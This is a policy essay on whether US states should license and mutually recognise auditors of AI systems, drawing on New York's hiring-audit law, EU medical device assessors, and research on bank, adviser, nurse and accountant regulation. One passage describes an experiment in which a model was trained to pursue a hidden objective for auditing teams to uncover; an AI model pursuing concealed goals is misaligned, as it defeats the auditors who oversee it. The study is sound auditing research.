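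Employers whose audits showed bad results had a further reason not to post them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

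Licensing auditors would not have prevented any of this. It might have made matters worse, because a stricter auditor gives an employer with a biased tool more reason to claim that the law does not apply.

### Mistakes a licence might have caught

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, who disagreed about what made someone a legitimate auditor. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

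In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every published audit they could find up to November 2024. Their 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three of those auditors produced 56 per cent of the reports, so the absence of a licence had not created a very competitive market. Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated scores, which contain no information about real applicants. In other reports, the selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

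A licensing board could have tested auditors on these basics, disciplined those who got them wrong, and settled how to apply the formula. The ratio compares each group with the most successful one, so it should never exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to use for comparison. This is a problem for critics who want to wait for standards, because the city had prescribed a formula simple enough to work out by hand and auditors still applied it differently.

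Most of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues describe were nevertheless within the rules. In 83 per cent of audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and no auditor can calculate a reliable ratio from missing data. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers and leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Software vendors often held the data and did not have to hand it over, and a licence for auditors would not have changed that either.

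### Who checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Hoodline (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. One reason may be that complaints did not get through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

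The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of audits, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not cover the far more numerous employers that published nothing.

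Some of the 17 problems were the kind a licensing board is meant to catch. But the city already had the published audits and a technology office it could have consulted, and it made little use of either. A licensing board with similar staff and habits would probably have missed the same problems.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer work with the technology office. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

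Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If the number and quality of audits rise, that would suggest a city can get much of what it wants from enforcement alone.

New York's experience supports fixing employers' duties before licensing auditors. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their purpose, so that an employer could not escape the law by describing its hiring process differently. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Both changes would cost less than a licensing system and address larger failures.

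The lesson applies less well to Illinois's law, which gives frontier developers much less room than New York's employers have to opt out of an audit or stay silent about it. The Illinois law is weaker on the auditor's competence and independence, and a licence could help with both if someone could devise a fair licensing test.

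## Whether competence can be recognised without a shared standard

A state that cannot test AI auditors well will license some bad ones. At first this harms only people who rely on that state's licences, but once other states accept those licences, people there are harmed too. Critics of reciprocity conclude that states should not recognise each other's auditors until they share a standard. Supporters can reply that a single national examiner would also make mistakes, with no second examiner to catch them. Simple arithmetic helps show when each side is right.

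### How the easiest state sets the standard

The critics' argument has four premises:

- Every state accepts every other state's licence without examining the holder again.
- Auditors can apply in whichever state they like.
- Some states have lower standards than others.
- Auditors who would fail in a strict state know where the standard is lower and can afford to apply there.

Suppose California requires a score of 80 on some scale of skill, Illinois 70 and a third state 50, and each state recognises the others' licences. An auditor who would score 55 can get a licence in the third state and then work in California, so the national minimum is 50. That minimum falls if a state with a lower requirement joins, but it doesn't rise if a stricter one does.

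A licence may be easiest to get in a small state whose officials act in good faith but cannot tell a good evaluation from a poor one. A state that wanted evaluators' fees or jobs might make the problem worse by lowering its standard on purpose.

Good auditors might still seek California's licence to impress their clients, and in some markets that would keep standards up. This is less likely to work where the client benefits from a lenient report. Under Illinois's act, for example, the developer chooses its own auditor. The risk is greater if a licence also brings legal protection, as in Minnesota's bill, because a developer could then use an auditor licensed in the least demanding state to help defeat an injured person's claim. This is one way a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, a risk the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about.

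The argument fails if any of its premises is false. It largely doesn't apply to accountants, because they all take the same examination. The insurance regulators who turned away agents from states without fingerprint checks were in effect rejecting the first premise.

States could also stop evaluators from choosing where to apply by requiring them to get their licence where most of their staff work. An evaluator could then not qualify elsewhere just by renting an office. This rule would work well for AI evaluators because moving a small team of specialists is much harder than changing a registered address. However, an evaluator wrongly refused by its home state would have nowhere else to apply.

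### When every state is equally strict

A common written standard does not remove the problem, because examiners make mistakes. Suppose every state requires the same skills and each licensing board wrongly passes an unfit applicant with probability *p*. If the boards' mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* boards refuse the applicant is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one passes the applicant is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

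If each board has a 5 per cent chance of licensing an unfit applicant, and the boards decide independently, an unfit applicant who applies to 20 boards has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one licence. The chance passes 50 per cent at 14 applications. Under full recognition, one licence is enough to work everywhere.

Here *n* is the number of states that examine AI auditors, not the number that accept the licences. If only three states set up serious examinations, the risk is about 14 per cent. Reciprocity among a few states is therefore much safer than in the example with 20 boards, but the risk grows as more states issue their own licences.

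The risk depends on the number of attempts, so a single federal board could have the same problem. If it let an unfit applicant try 20 times, with an independent examination each time, the risk of licensing that applicant would again be 64 per cent. Any licensing law needs a limit on repeat applications.

Having several boards also helps good applicants, which matters a great deal in such a small field. Suppose each board independently makes the mistake of refusing a sound evaluator one time in five. The country then loses that evaluator 20 per cent of the time with one board, but less than 1 per cent of the time with three, because all three would have to refuse.

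The table uses these two error rates and assumes that boards make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for a nationwide licence | Chance that an unfit applicant gets one | Chance that a sound applicant gets one |
|---|---|---|
| One board, one attempt | 5% | 80% |
| Approval by any one of 3 boards | 14% | 99% |
| Approval by any one of 20 boards | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Approval by at least 2 of 20 boards | 26% | Nearly 100% |
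| Approval by at least 2 of 3 boards | 0.7% | 90% |

Being able to try a second and third board gives competent applicants almost all the benefit they can get from reapplying. Further boards mainly help unfit applicants. A limit of three attempts would therefore keep most of the benefit of reciprocity and avoid most of the harm.

As the last row shows, if an evaluator needed approval from two of three state boards, the states would admit fewer unfit applicants than a single federal board and also reject fewer sound ones. This is probably the best mathematical argument for keeping several examiners. It would require two or three full assessments per applicant, which is manageable with a dozen applicants, but many more might require more experts than the states could find.

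### When boards make the same mistakes

Real boards' errors would be correlated, because the boards would consult the same few experts, copy each other's rules and perhaps use the same test. If all of them relied on one test with one blind spot, they would all pass the same unfit applicants, and the risk would stay at 5 per cent however many boards there were.

Different boards probably miss some, but not all, of the same unfit applicants. Suppose one unfit applicant in ten has a weakness that is hard to detect, so that each board passes such an applicant half the time, and that boards always reject the other nine. Each board then passes 5 per cent of unfit applicants on average. If unfit applicants apply to 20 boards, about 10 per cent get a licence somewhere, compared with 64 per cent if each of them had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing at every board.

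The usual figure therefore overstates the danger of reciprocity, but the same overlap in the boards' mistakes weakens the case for having several boards. In this example, the two-out-of-three rule would let through 5 per cent of unfit applicants, no better than one board. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. Officials know that one board is wrong when California refuses an evaluator that Illinois has approved, but they have no reason to look again when both boards make the same mistake.

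A single federal board's mistakes would apply in every state. Suppose an unfit auditor applied to fifty state boards that did not recognise each other's licences, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly admitting it. The auditor would get into two or three states on average. A federal board with the same error rate would admit it to all fifty states one time in twenty and otherwise to none, so the average would be the same. But under separate state licences, a developer that hired the bad auditor for a product sold nationwide would probably have to hire other auditors for the states that had refused it, and one of them might find what the bad auditor had missed. Under a federal licence, the bad auditor's report might be the only one.

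### How Europe recognised medical device assessors

Europe has tried something close to full recognition for medical devices. Before a company can sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the European Union, an outside assessor called a notified body must certify it. National governments approve these bodies, and the manufacturer can choose one from any member state and use its certificate to sell throughout the EU. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 notified bodies. Under the rules of that time, they varied in how closely they examined devices, according to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*.

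The scandal that discredited the system involved a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP told its notified body that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but it used industrial silicone in many of them. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The fraud stayed hidden until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and inspectors always announced their visits. Investigators became suspicious only when unusually many implants ruptured.

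The PIP scandal is poor evidence that manufacturers shopped for a weak assessor, though people often cite it as proof. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German organisation. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reported that a French appeal court had cleared TÜV Rheinland of wrongdoing, though France's highest court set that judgment aside in 2018. Notified bodies had the legal power to arrive unannounced and, according to the European Commission, had never used it. Any other body would probably have given PIP the same warning of inspections, so the scandal is a better example of a mistake that all the examiners shared.

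Journalists produced more direct evidence of uneven standards. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* describes how the BMJ, a medical journal, and other publications invented a hip implant to show how a manufacturer could get a substandard product past the checks. The assessors did not know it was a test, so the journalists could see how an ordinary customer would be treated.

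### What the joint assessments found

After the scandal, national governments re-examined their notified bodies. By the end of 2012, nearly all countries with bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' approval, although at least eight countries had restricted a body's work or ordered corrections.

From February 2013, officials from several countries and the European Commission inspected notified bodies alongside the national authorities that had approved them. By May 2014 they had inspected at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries with notified bodies. Each time they found between 5 and 20 breaches of the rules, and in about half the countries some were major. Common problems included poor evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical data. Only 5 of 22 bodies had carried out unannounced audits, two years or more after the PIP fraud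 came to light.

National regulators had reviewed their own bodies and re-approved most of them, but inspectors from abroad then found faults in every one they visited. Some of the faults were presumably minor, but the results suggest that an American state's assurance about its own auditors is worth much less than an inspection in which other states take part.

The number of bodies that lost their approval is less certain. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, found five sanctioned bodies in the Commission's database after the first twelve joint inspections, of which four had lost an approval and one was suspended. Two were in Turkey and the others in Lithuania, Slovakia and Britain, so the sanctioned bodies were not all in small countries. The head of the notified bodies' association counted at least two removals, two suspensions and two voluntary withdrawals. The Commission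 later attributed only one complete loss of approval to a joint inspection, and said several other bodies had stopped work before an inspection or without one.

The overall number fell from 75 in late 2013 to 58 over several years. Scrutiny seems to have caused much of the decline, though not always through formal sanctions. Clinica reported, for example, that two members of the association had decided they would not meet its code of conduct.

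### What Europe's common standard achieved

In September 2013 the European Commission began requiring joint inspections before a country could approve a notified body. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) explained that agreeing on the criteria would not be enough, because countries assessed bodies differently and the differences were growing. A law that required every American state to look for "demonstrated competence" would have the same weakness.

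A European Commission review concluded that joint inspections had helped countries interpret the criteria in the same way, and a stricter regulation that began to apply in 2021 kept the inspections. But the Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that approval and oversight of notified bodies remained uneven. National authorities still supervise the bodies in different ways after approval, with no direct central oversight. More manufacturers disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more consistent.

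The stricter process was also slow. Approval of a notified body under the new regulation has taken 1,041 days on average, though a recent applicant needed 745. Only 11 bodies had approval in February 2020, compared with 51 in October 2025. The shortage threatened supplies of older devices, and lawmakers extended the deadlines for recertifying them several times. The highest-risk devices now have until the end of 2027. No major safety crisis has occurred under the new rules, but many older devices are still moving over to them, so it is too early to give the rules much credit.

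For *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*, Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025) asked 40 notified bodies about high-risk devices assessed under the old rules between 2012 and 2021, and 13 replied. One body had issued 563 certificates and refused none, while another had issued 441 and refused 75, or about one application in seven. The gap is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that the first body was lax. Its clients may have had better devices, or may have withdrawn weak applications before a formal refusal.

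Defenders of Europe's system can point out that patients there often got new devices several years earlier than Americans, whose devices go through one agency, the Food and Drug Administration. But some of those devices had too little evidence behind them and later had to come off the market. *Legal and Regulatory Challenges for Emerging Regenerative Medicine Solutions for Diabetes* adds that some French and British patients received products that the United States had already banned. This is roughly what we would expect when approval from any one of many bodies is enough, since good and bad products both have more chances to get through.

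### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

European inspectors could check a notified body's files against detailed rules. AI evaluators have few such rules, so a shared standard would have to test more directly whether they find real problems. The most obvious method is the planted-fault test already suggested for a national licence, which is similar to the journalists' test with a fake hip.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had neither the model's internal weights nor its training data, failed. The experiment shows that auditors can be tested on a model with a known flaw, but every applicant must have the same access, or examiners may mistake limited access for a lack of skill.

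Medical laboratories already face tests of this kind. American federal rules require most of them to analyse a set of five samples three times a year and get at least 80 per cent of the answers right. The examiners know the correct answers in advance, and a laboratory that repeatedly fails can lose the right to perform the type of analysis it failed.

A test for AI evaluators would need more than a handful of planted faults. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90 per cent of faults, a poor one finds 60 per cent, and the pass mark is 80 per cent. With ten faults, the poor evaluator has a 17 per cent chance of passing. With twenty, that chance falls to 5 per cent, but the good evaluator still has about a 4 per cent chance of failing. This calculation treats all faults as equally hard to find and unrelated to each other, so a real test would need more faults.

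Building twenty realistic faults would be expensive, and states could hardly afford separate tests. The faults would probably have to come from one shared source, no matter who examined the evaluators.

### Repeating evaluations and reviewing the reviewers

A blind repeat evaluation uses real models instead of planted faults. A second team examines the same model without seeing the first team's results. If the two reports differ, an expert panel can find out why.

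Agreement rates can mislead because serious findings are rare. If two evaluators each called 5 per cent of models dangerous at random, they would still agree about 90.5 per cent of the time, mostly on models that both called safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two evaluators agreed on 95 per cent of models, their kappa would be only about 0.47.

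In an inter-laboratory comparison, many evaluators measure the same thing on the same frozen version of a model. This shows whether a method gives consistent results across evaluators, but not whether those results are right, since all the evaluators may underestimate the model for the same reason. Developers would also have to provide the model, and a comparison among nine organisations would occupy a large part of the field.

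Peer review, which accounting firms already undergo, would cost less. But the field is so small that the reviewers would be competitors, former colleagues or both. Europe's joint inspections may be a better model, with officials from several states and a few outside specialists on each team. States that took part in an inspection would have more reason to trust its result.

### Assurance levels

The public can learn something about an auditor from a licence, but very little about how far to trust a particular report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to address this. The paper comes from AVERI and many other organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose staff would be among those needing accreditation.

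At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers adopt this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

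States could use the levels to recognise each other's licences one level at a time. An evaluator's first-level licence might be valid in every state, while the second level would require a harder test. Illinois could then accept California's first-level licence without relying on California's assessment of who is competent to do more difficult work. Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialities.

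The assurance levels do not measure an auditor's skill, though. An incompetent team with excellent access could meet every requirement of the second level and still miss the problem. The levels would work best alongside a practical test, and regulators should be wary of accepting a high level in place of one.

### How far evaluators agree

There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators of frontier models agree with each other. In November 2024 government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that small differences in method could affect the results. The institutes were cooperating, so independent evaluators using their own methods would probably disagree more.

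Evidence from simpler audits suggests that a shared written rule leaves more room for disagreement than its drafters expect. Auditors of New York hiring tools applied even a simple formula differently. In the European survey, notified bodies had very different refusal rates, though they worked under the same directives. Neither case shows how often two competent AI evaluators would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

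The 5 per cent error rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate for a board that licenses AI evaluators. If it were 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 independent boards would wrongly grant a licence would be 18 per cent. That chance would rise to 96 per cent if the error rate were 15 per cent. A state that wanted others to recognise its licences could start by measuring its own error rate, for example by sending its examiners a few fictitious applications.

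### How fast findings and methods go out of date

An accountant's opinion covers the accounts for a year that has ended, but a finding about an AI system may lose its value much sooner because the developer keeps changing the model, the software around it and who can use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 show how quickly a review can become outdated. By the second, METR thought newer models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

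Evaluation methods become outdated, just as findings do. A test that all the newest models pass no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones, and an evaluator whose licence rests on that test may have little else to offer. If American regulators took as long as European ones have on average, an evaluator that applied in January 2027 would get its licence in November 2029. Officials would have assessed its methods for testing models that hardly anyone still used. Europe's system is therefore a good model for how to inspect assessors, but it takes too long.

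### Comparing the remedies

A common practical test does most to stop applicants from seeking out the most lenient state, because every state has to use the same questions. It works whether the states or a federal office owns the test. However, any gap in the test then affects every licence. States could reduce this risk by sharing a set of planted faults for part of the examination and letting each board choose the rest. Developing a good test would probably take years, so it cannot help with Illinois's first audits.

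States can recognise each other's licences conditionally before they share a standard. Illinois could require that its own inspectors join the assessment before it accepts a California licence, or it could accept the licence only for dangers that the evaluator has shown it can test for. It could also require that the evaluator applied in its real home state and had no more than two earlier refusals. These conditions directly discourage evaluators from seeking a licence in whichever state is easiest. But if each state wrote its own list of conditions, some of the paperwork that reciprocity is supposed to remove would return, so states would do better to agree on one list.

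States can also recognise reports without recognising the people who wrote them, as California's SB 813 allows in a limited way. Medical device regulators have gone further with the Medical Device Single Audit Program, under which one audit of a manufacturer can serve several countries' regulators. The European Union is only an observer, but 13 of its notified bodies also do audits for the programme, according to the European Commission. The Commission says combined audits have supported more than 1,600 European certificates. EU guidance covers how notified bodies should use the programme's reports in later checks on manufacturers.

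For frontier AI, recognising reports looks like the most practical first step. A handful of developers would produce perhaps a dozen reports a year, and states could pay one expert team to read them all. The team would need the evidence behind each report, since a polished summary can hide careless tests. Developers that will not show unredacted reports to a parliament are unlikely to send them willingly to several state agencies, so legislatures would have to require disclosure.

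Expiry dates address outdated reports and licences, but not shopping around for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A report might apply to one version of a model under one monitoring system, and lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance with fresh reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For licences, it would make sense for the approval of a particular method to expire every year and for the basic licence to last longer. Regulators would need enough examiners to handle the renewals. Europe set deadlines without enough approved bodies to meet them and had to postpone them repeatedly.

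Shared records of discipline cost little and would help under any of these arrangements, but only if they are complete. In 2013 Europe's public database showed when a notified body had lost its approval. It could not show that regulators had forbidden one to take new customers, so a manufacturer elsewhere might never find out, according to Maxwell. A useful record for AI auditors would include restrictions and refusals, with reasons. But if every board saw that California had refused an evaluator and did the same, one wrongful refusal would bar that evaluator nationwide. Boards could avoid this by reaching a provisional decision before opening the record.

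The states would also have to agree on what happens to an auditor's reports after it loses its licence. When a European notified body lost its approval, its certificates for the affected products generally became invalid, and manufacturers had to find another body before they could sell new batches. During a suspension, existing certificates stayed valid, but manufacturers generally could not change or renew them. Automatic cancellation would be harsh on an AI developer that had hired the auditor in good faith, particularly with so few replacements available, but leaving every report in force would protect a developer that had chosen a bad auditor on purpose. It would be fairer to give a second auditor a fixed period to repeat the most important tests, which would also show how much the first auditor had missed.

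## What the record of state and federal supervision shows

No state or federal office has yet licensed an AI evaluator, so nobody knows which would be stricter or how much a licence would hinder evaluators. Economists have studied both questions in other occupations by comparing state and federal supervisors of banks and investment advisers, and by measuring what happened when nurses and accountants could work in another state without a second licence. Some of these findings apply to AI evaluators much better than others.

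### Two examiners for the same bank

Firms that can choose their regulator may pick a lenient one, which makes simple comparisons of state and federal regulators misleading. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by studying banks whose state and federal examiners alternated on a fixed schedule. From the mid-1990s, state officials examined many state-chartered banks in one cycle, and the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examined them in the next. Each cycle lasted 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks. Because the rotation was fixed, a consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank most likely came from the examiners.

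Examiners rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. Federal examiners made 69 per cent of the downgrades to 3 or worse, which signal real concern. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which probably depends most on the examiner's judgement. The federal agencies also seem to have differed. At the banks each shared with the states, the Federal Reserve made 73 per cent of the downgrades and the FDIC made 60 per cent.

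Banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits during the federal turns, though they did not lend less. The effects were small but consistent with federal examiners making banks admit to losses.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined whether banks fared better under stricter supervision. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and banks that state examiners had treated more leniently were more likely to get into serious trouble later. These findings suggest that leniency led banks to delay fixing their problems, but they do not prove it, because state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, and banks are more likely to fail there anyway.

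Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including regulators' hopes of a job at a bank.

Concern for the local economy could easily affect AI licensing. California has far more to lose than Illinois if OpenAI or Anthropic slows down, so its officials may be reluctant to bar an evaluator that those companies like. Federal officials are not neutral either. An administration worried about competition with China might be lenient with AI developers, much as a state is with its banks in a recession.

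The size of the gap between state and federal bank examiners is a poor guide to how much state and federal AI regulators would disagree. The rotation covered banks that had earned one of the top two ratings at their last examination, and both sets of examiners used the same scale. AI regulators have no such scale, so they might disagree much more, or for reasons unrelated to strictness.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that supervision became more lenient when state and federal examiners began taking turns instead of supervising banks at the same time, and that state upgrades partly reversed federal downgrades. If a state and a federal office supervised the same AI evaluators, they would therefore do better to inspect them together, as European officials have done with notified bodies.

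### Advisers who changed regulators

In 2012, Congress moved mid-sized investment advisers from the SEC to the states, which gave economists a second chance to compare the two levels of government. The advisers' duties to clients and the process for filing a complaint stayed the same. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that managed less than $1 billion and stayed with the SEC.

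From 2009 to 2014, clients complained about 1.07 per cent of individual advisers in an average year. After some firms moved to state supervision, their complaint rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the rate at other firms. That is 30 to 40 per cent of the average rate, but only about 5,800 advisers a year worked at the firms that moved, so roughly 20 more of them received a complaint each year.

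There were more complaints that advisers had misrepresented investments or failed to put clients first, and more that alleged large losses. Allegations of outright fraud did not clearly increase.

More complaints do not necessarily mean worse advice. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, pointed out that a new regulator may be better or worse at detecting misconduct, and may raise more or fewer false alarms. If state officials were easier to reach, they might have received more complaints for that reason alone.

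Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest staff per adviser, the lowest salaries or the slowest budget growth, and at firms far from the regulator's office. If good state regulators had been encouraging people to complain, we would expect the opposite pattern. State regulators also seemed less likely to act after a complaint, although that estimate is imprecise. Complaints about firms fell when they grew large enough to return to SEC supervision.

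After the move, the SEC had fewer firms of this kind to watch and may have supervised the rest better, so part of the gap may reflect improvement at the SEC rather than decline in the states.

For AI, the finding about resources matters more than the average difference between state and federal supervision. H.R. 9925 authorises no money for its licensing office, so that office could resemble the weakest state regulators in the study. A state agency with enough well-paid experts might do better, though only a few states could afford one.

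Complaints would be a much worse measure of AI evaluators than of investment advisers. An investor who complains about an adviser is usually the one the adviser harmed. An AI evaluator's client is the developer, which has more reason to complain about a strict evaluator than about a careless one. The people a missed danger could harm may not know that anyone evaluated the model. A licensing office that counted complaints might therefore mark down the best evaluators.

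AI evaluators also have different clients. The rise in complaints came mainly from firms whose clients were mostly ordinary investors, whereas AI developers have more lawyers and technical experts than any licensing office is likely to have. A regulator that wanted to discipline a lenient evaluator might have to argue with both the evaluator and a client worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How far licences stop people from moving

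State licences should discourage people from moving to another state, but many licensed workers have other reasons to stay. A barber who moves far away loses his customers even if he stays in the same state and doesn't need a new licence. Johnson and Kleiner (2018), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, accounted for this by looking at people who had moved at least 50 miles and lived outside the state where they were born.

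In national survey data from 2005 to 2015, people in 22 occupations that every state licenses moved between states 5 per cent less often than people in other occupations, after adjustments. The gap was 28 per cent without the adjustments.

The gap was 7 per cent for occupations with a state-specific examination and 2 per cent for those with only national ones. This fits the argument that a common test makes licences easier to transfer, but Johnson and Kleiner do not claim that licensing rules caused the difference. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. In an earlier version, Johnson and Kleiner (2017) put the gap for occupations with state-specific examinations at 36 per cent. In the journal version, Johnson and Kleiner (2020) concluded that licensing reduces migration but explains only a small part of its long decline.

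These figures have little relevance to AI evaluators, who seldom need to move for their work. They are affected more by how long they must wait for permission to start. A model may be ready for release in six weeks, so an evaluator that needs three months to get a second state's approval would lose the job.

### What the nurses' compact changed

States joined the Nurse Licensure Compact at different times, which allows a more direct test of licence recognition. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, compared nurses before and after their state joined, using nurses in other states and health workers not covered by the compact as comparison groups. Their data included more than 1.8 million people between 1990 and 2012.

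After a state joined, its nurses were no more likely to have a job, work longer hours or work across a state line. This was true even in counties bordering another member state, where working across the line should have been easiest. Younger nurses may have moved between states a little more often, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

Other researchers have found larger effects. Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID* cites work by Shakya, Ghosh and Norris, who found that the compact made nurses 11 per cent more likely to move and work in other member states. Brookings concludes that the compact increases mobility, but that the size of the increase is uncertain. DePasquale and Stange's data also end six years before the compact's stricter version took effect and more states joined.

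The compact may have had little effect because nurses could already get a second licence by endorsement fairly easily. DePasquale and Stange report application fees from under $50 in Colorado to over $200 in Florida, and waits for a temporary licence of about ten days in Texas and up to six weeks in California. An AI evaluator seeking a second state's licence might have to defend its methods to a new panel of experts. Having its first licence recognised could save it far more than the compact saved nurses, so the weak results for nurses are weak evidence against recognising evaluators' licences across states.

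Nursing boards disciplined a smaller share of nurses with multistate licences than of other nurses in 2019, though critics of the compact had worried that it would let dangerous nurses move between states. *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License* (Zhong, Martin and Alexander, 2022) examined records for more than 4.8 million nurses. Boards disciplined 0.11 per cent of nurses with multistate licences, 0.23 per cent of nurses in states outside the compact, and 0.40 per cent of nurses in member states who had only a single-state licence.

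These figures make the compact look better than it should. The researchers worked for the national council of nursing boards, which had introduced it. Nurses with criminal convictions or past discipline may not qualify for a multistate licence, so those who hold one would be expected to have cleaner records. A fairer comparison includes every nurse in the member states, and it shows almost no difference between those states (0.24 per cent) and the rest (0.23 per cent).

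Zhong and colleagues argue that the low discipline rate for multistate nurses holds across age and sex. But in their tables they divide the number of disciplined nurses in each group by the number of all nurses, rather than the number in that group, so the results are not rates for men, women or any age group. They also counted 155 multistate nurses whom boards had disciplined for conduct in another member state, but they could not tell whether that number was high because they did not know how many nurses worked across state lines.

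Nursing boards can see much of what they punish, such as poor record-keeping, drug use and criminal convictions. But an AI evaluator could avoid discipline because nobody noticed what it missed. A low rate of discipline among visiting evaluators would therefore be weak evidence that recognising their licences was safe.

There is even less evidence on universal recognition. Border counties in states with such laws gained, on average, eleven extra taxpayers a year from neighbouring counties in states without them, but the effect faded at the level of whole states. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) on employment and migration assumed that universal recognition should have little effect on the quality of services. That assumption is reasonable for electricians, but whether it holds for AI evaluators is the main point in dispute.

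### What happened to accountants' prices and quality

Accountancy is the closest occupation to AI auditing. States gave out-of-state accountants practice privileges at different times, and *Labor Market Effects of Spatial Licensing Requirements* (Cascino, Tamayo and Vetter, 2021) uses the differences in timing to estimate the effects. Accountants' wages fell, mainly at smaller firms and among senior staff, but the number of jobs did not change. Prices also fell, mostly at local firms, and the researchers found no decline in the quality of the work.

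This is the best evidence for reciprocity. Local accountants faced more competition, and clients paid less for work that seems to have been just as good. But it is evidence about removing duplicate licences where a common examination already exists, and AI evaluators have no such examination.

The saving from reciprocity would also be different in AI, because evaluators already work for developers in any state without a licence. There are no protected local markets to open, so reciprocity would only remove a barrier that new state licences had created. Lower prices would not necessarily be an improvement, since a developer may pay less because the evaluator has done fewer tests.

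Research on the 150-hour education rule suggests caution in setting the standard for a licence. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) found that the rule reduced the number of both strong and weak candidates entering the profession. Accountants who qualified under the rule were no better than the rest, judged by their labour market outcomes. A research overview from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business adds that the extra education did not reduce misconduct. The rule also led to more mergers between audit firms, which left the market more concentrated.

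AI licensing offices could repeat this mistake by requiring advanced degrees or a fixed number of years in the field. Such requirements are easy to check, but they could exclude good evaluators without improving those who qualify.

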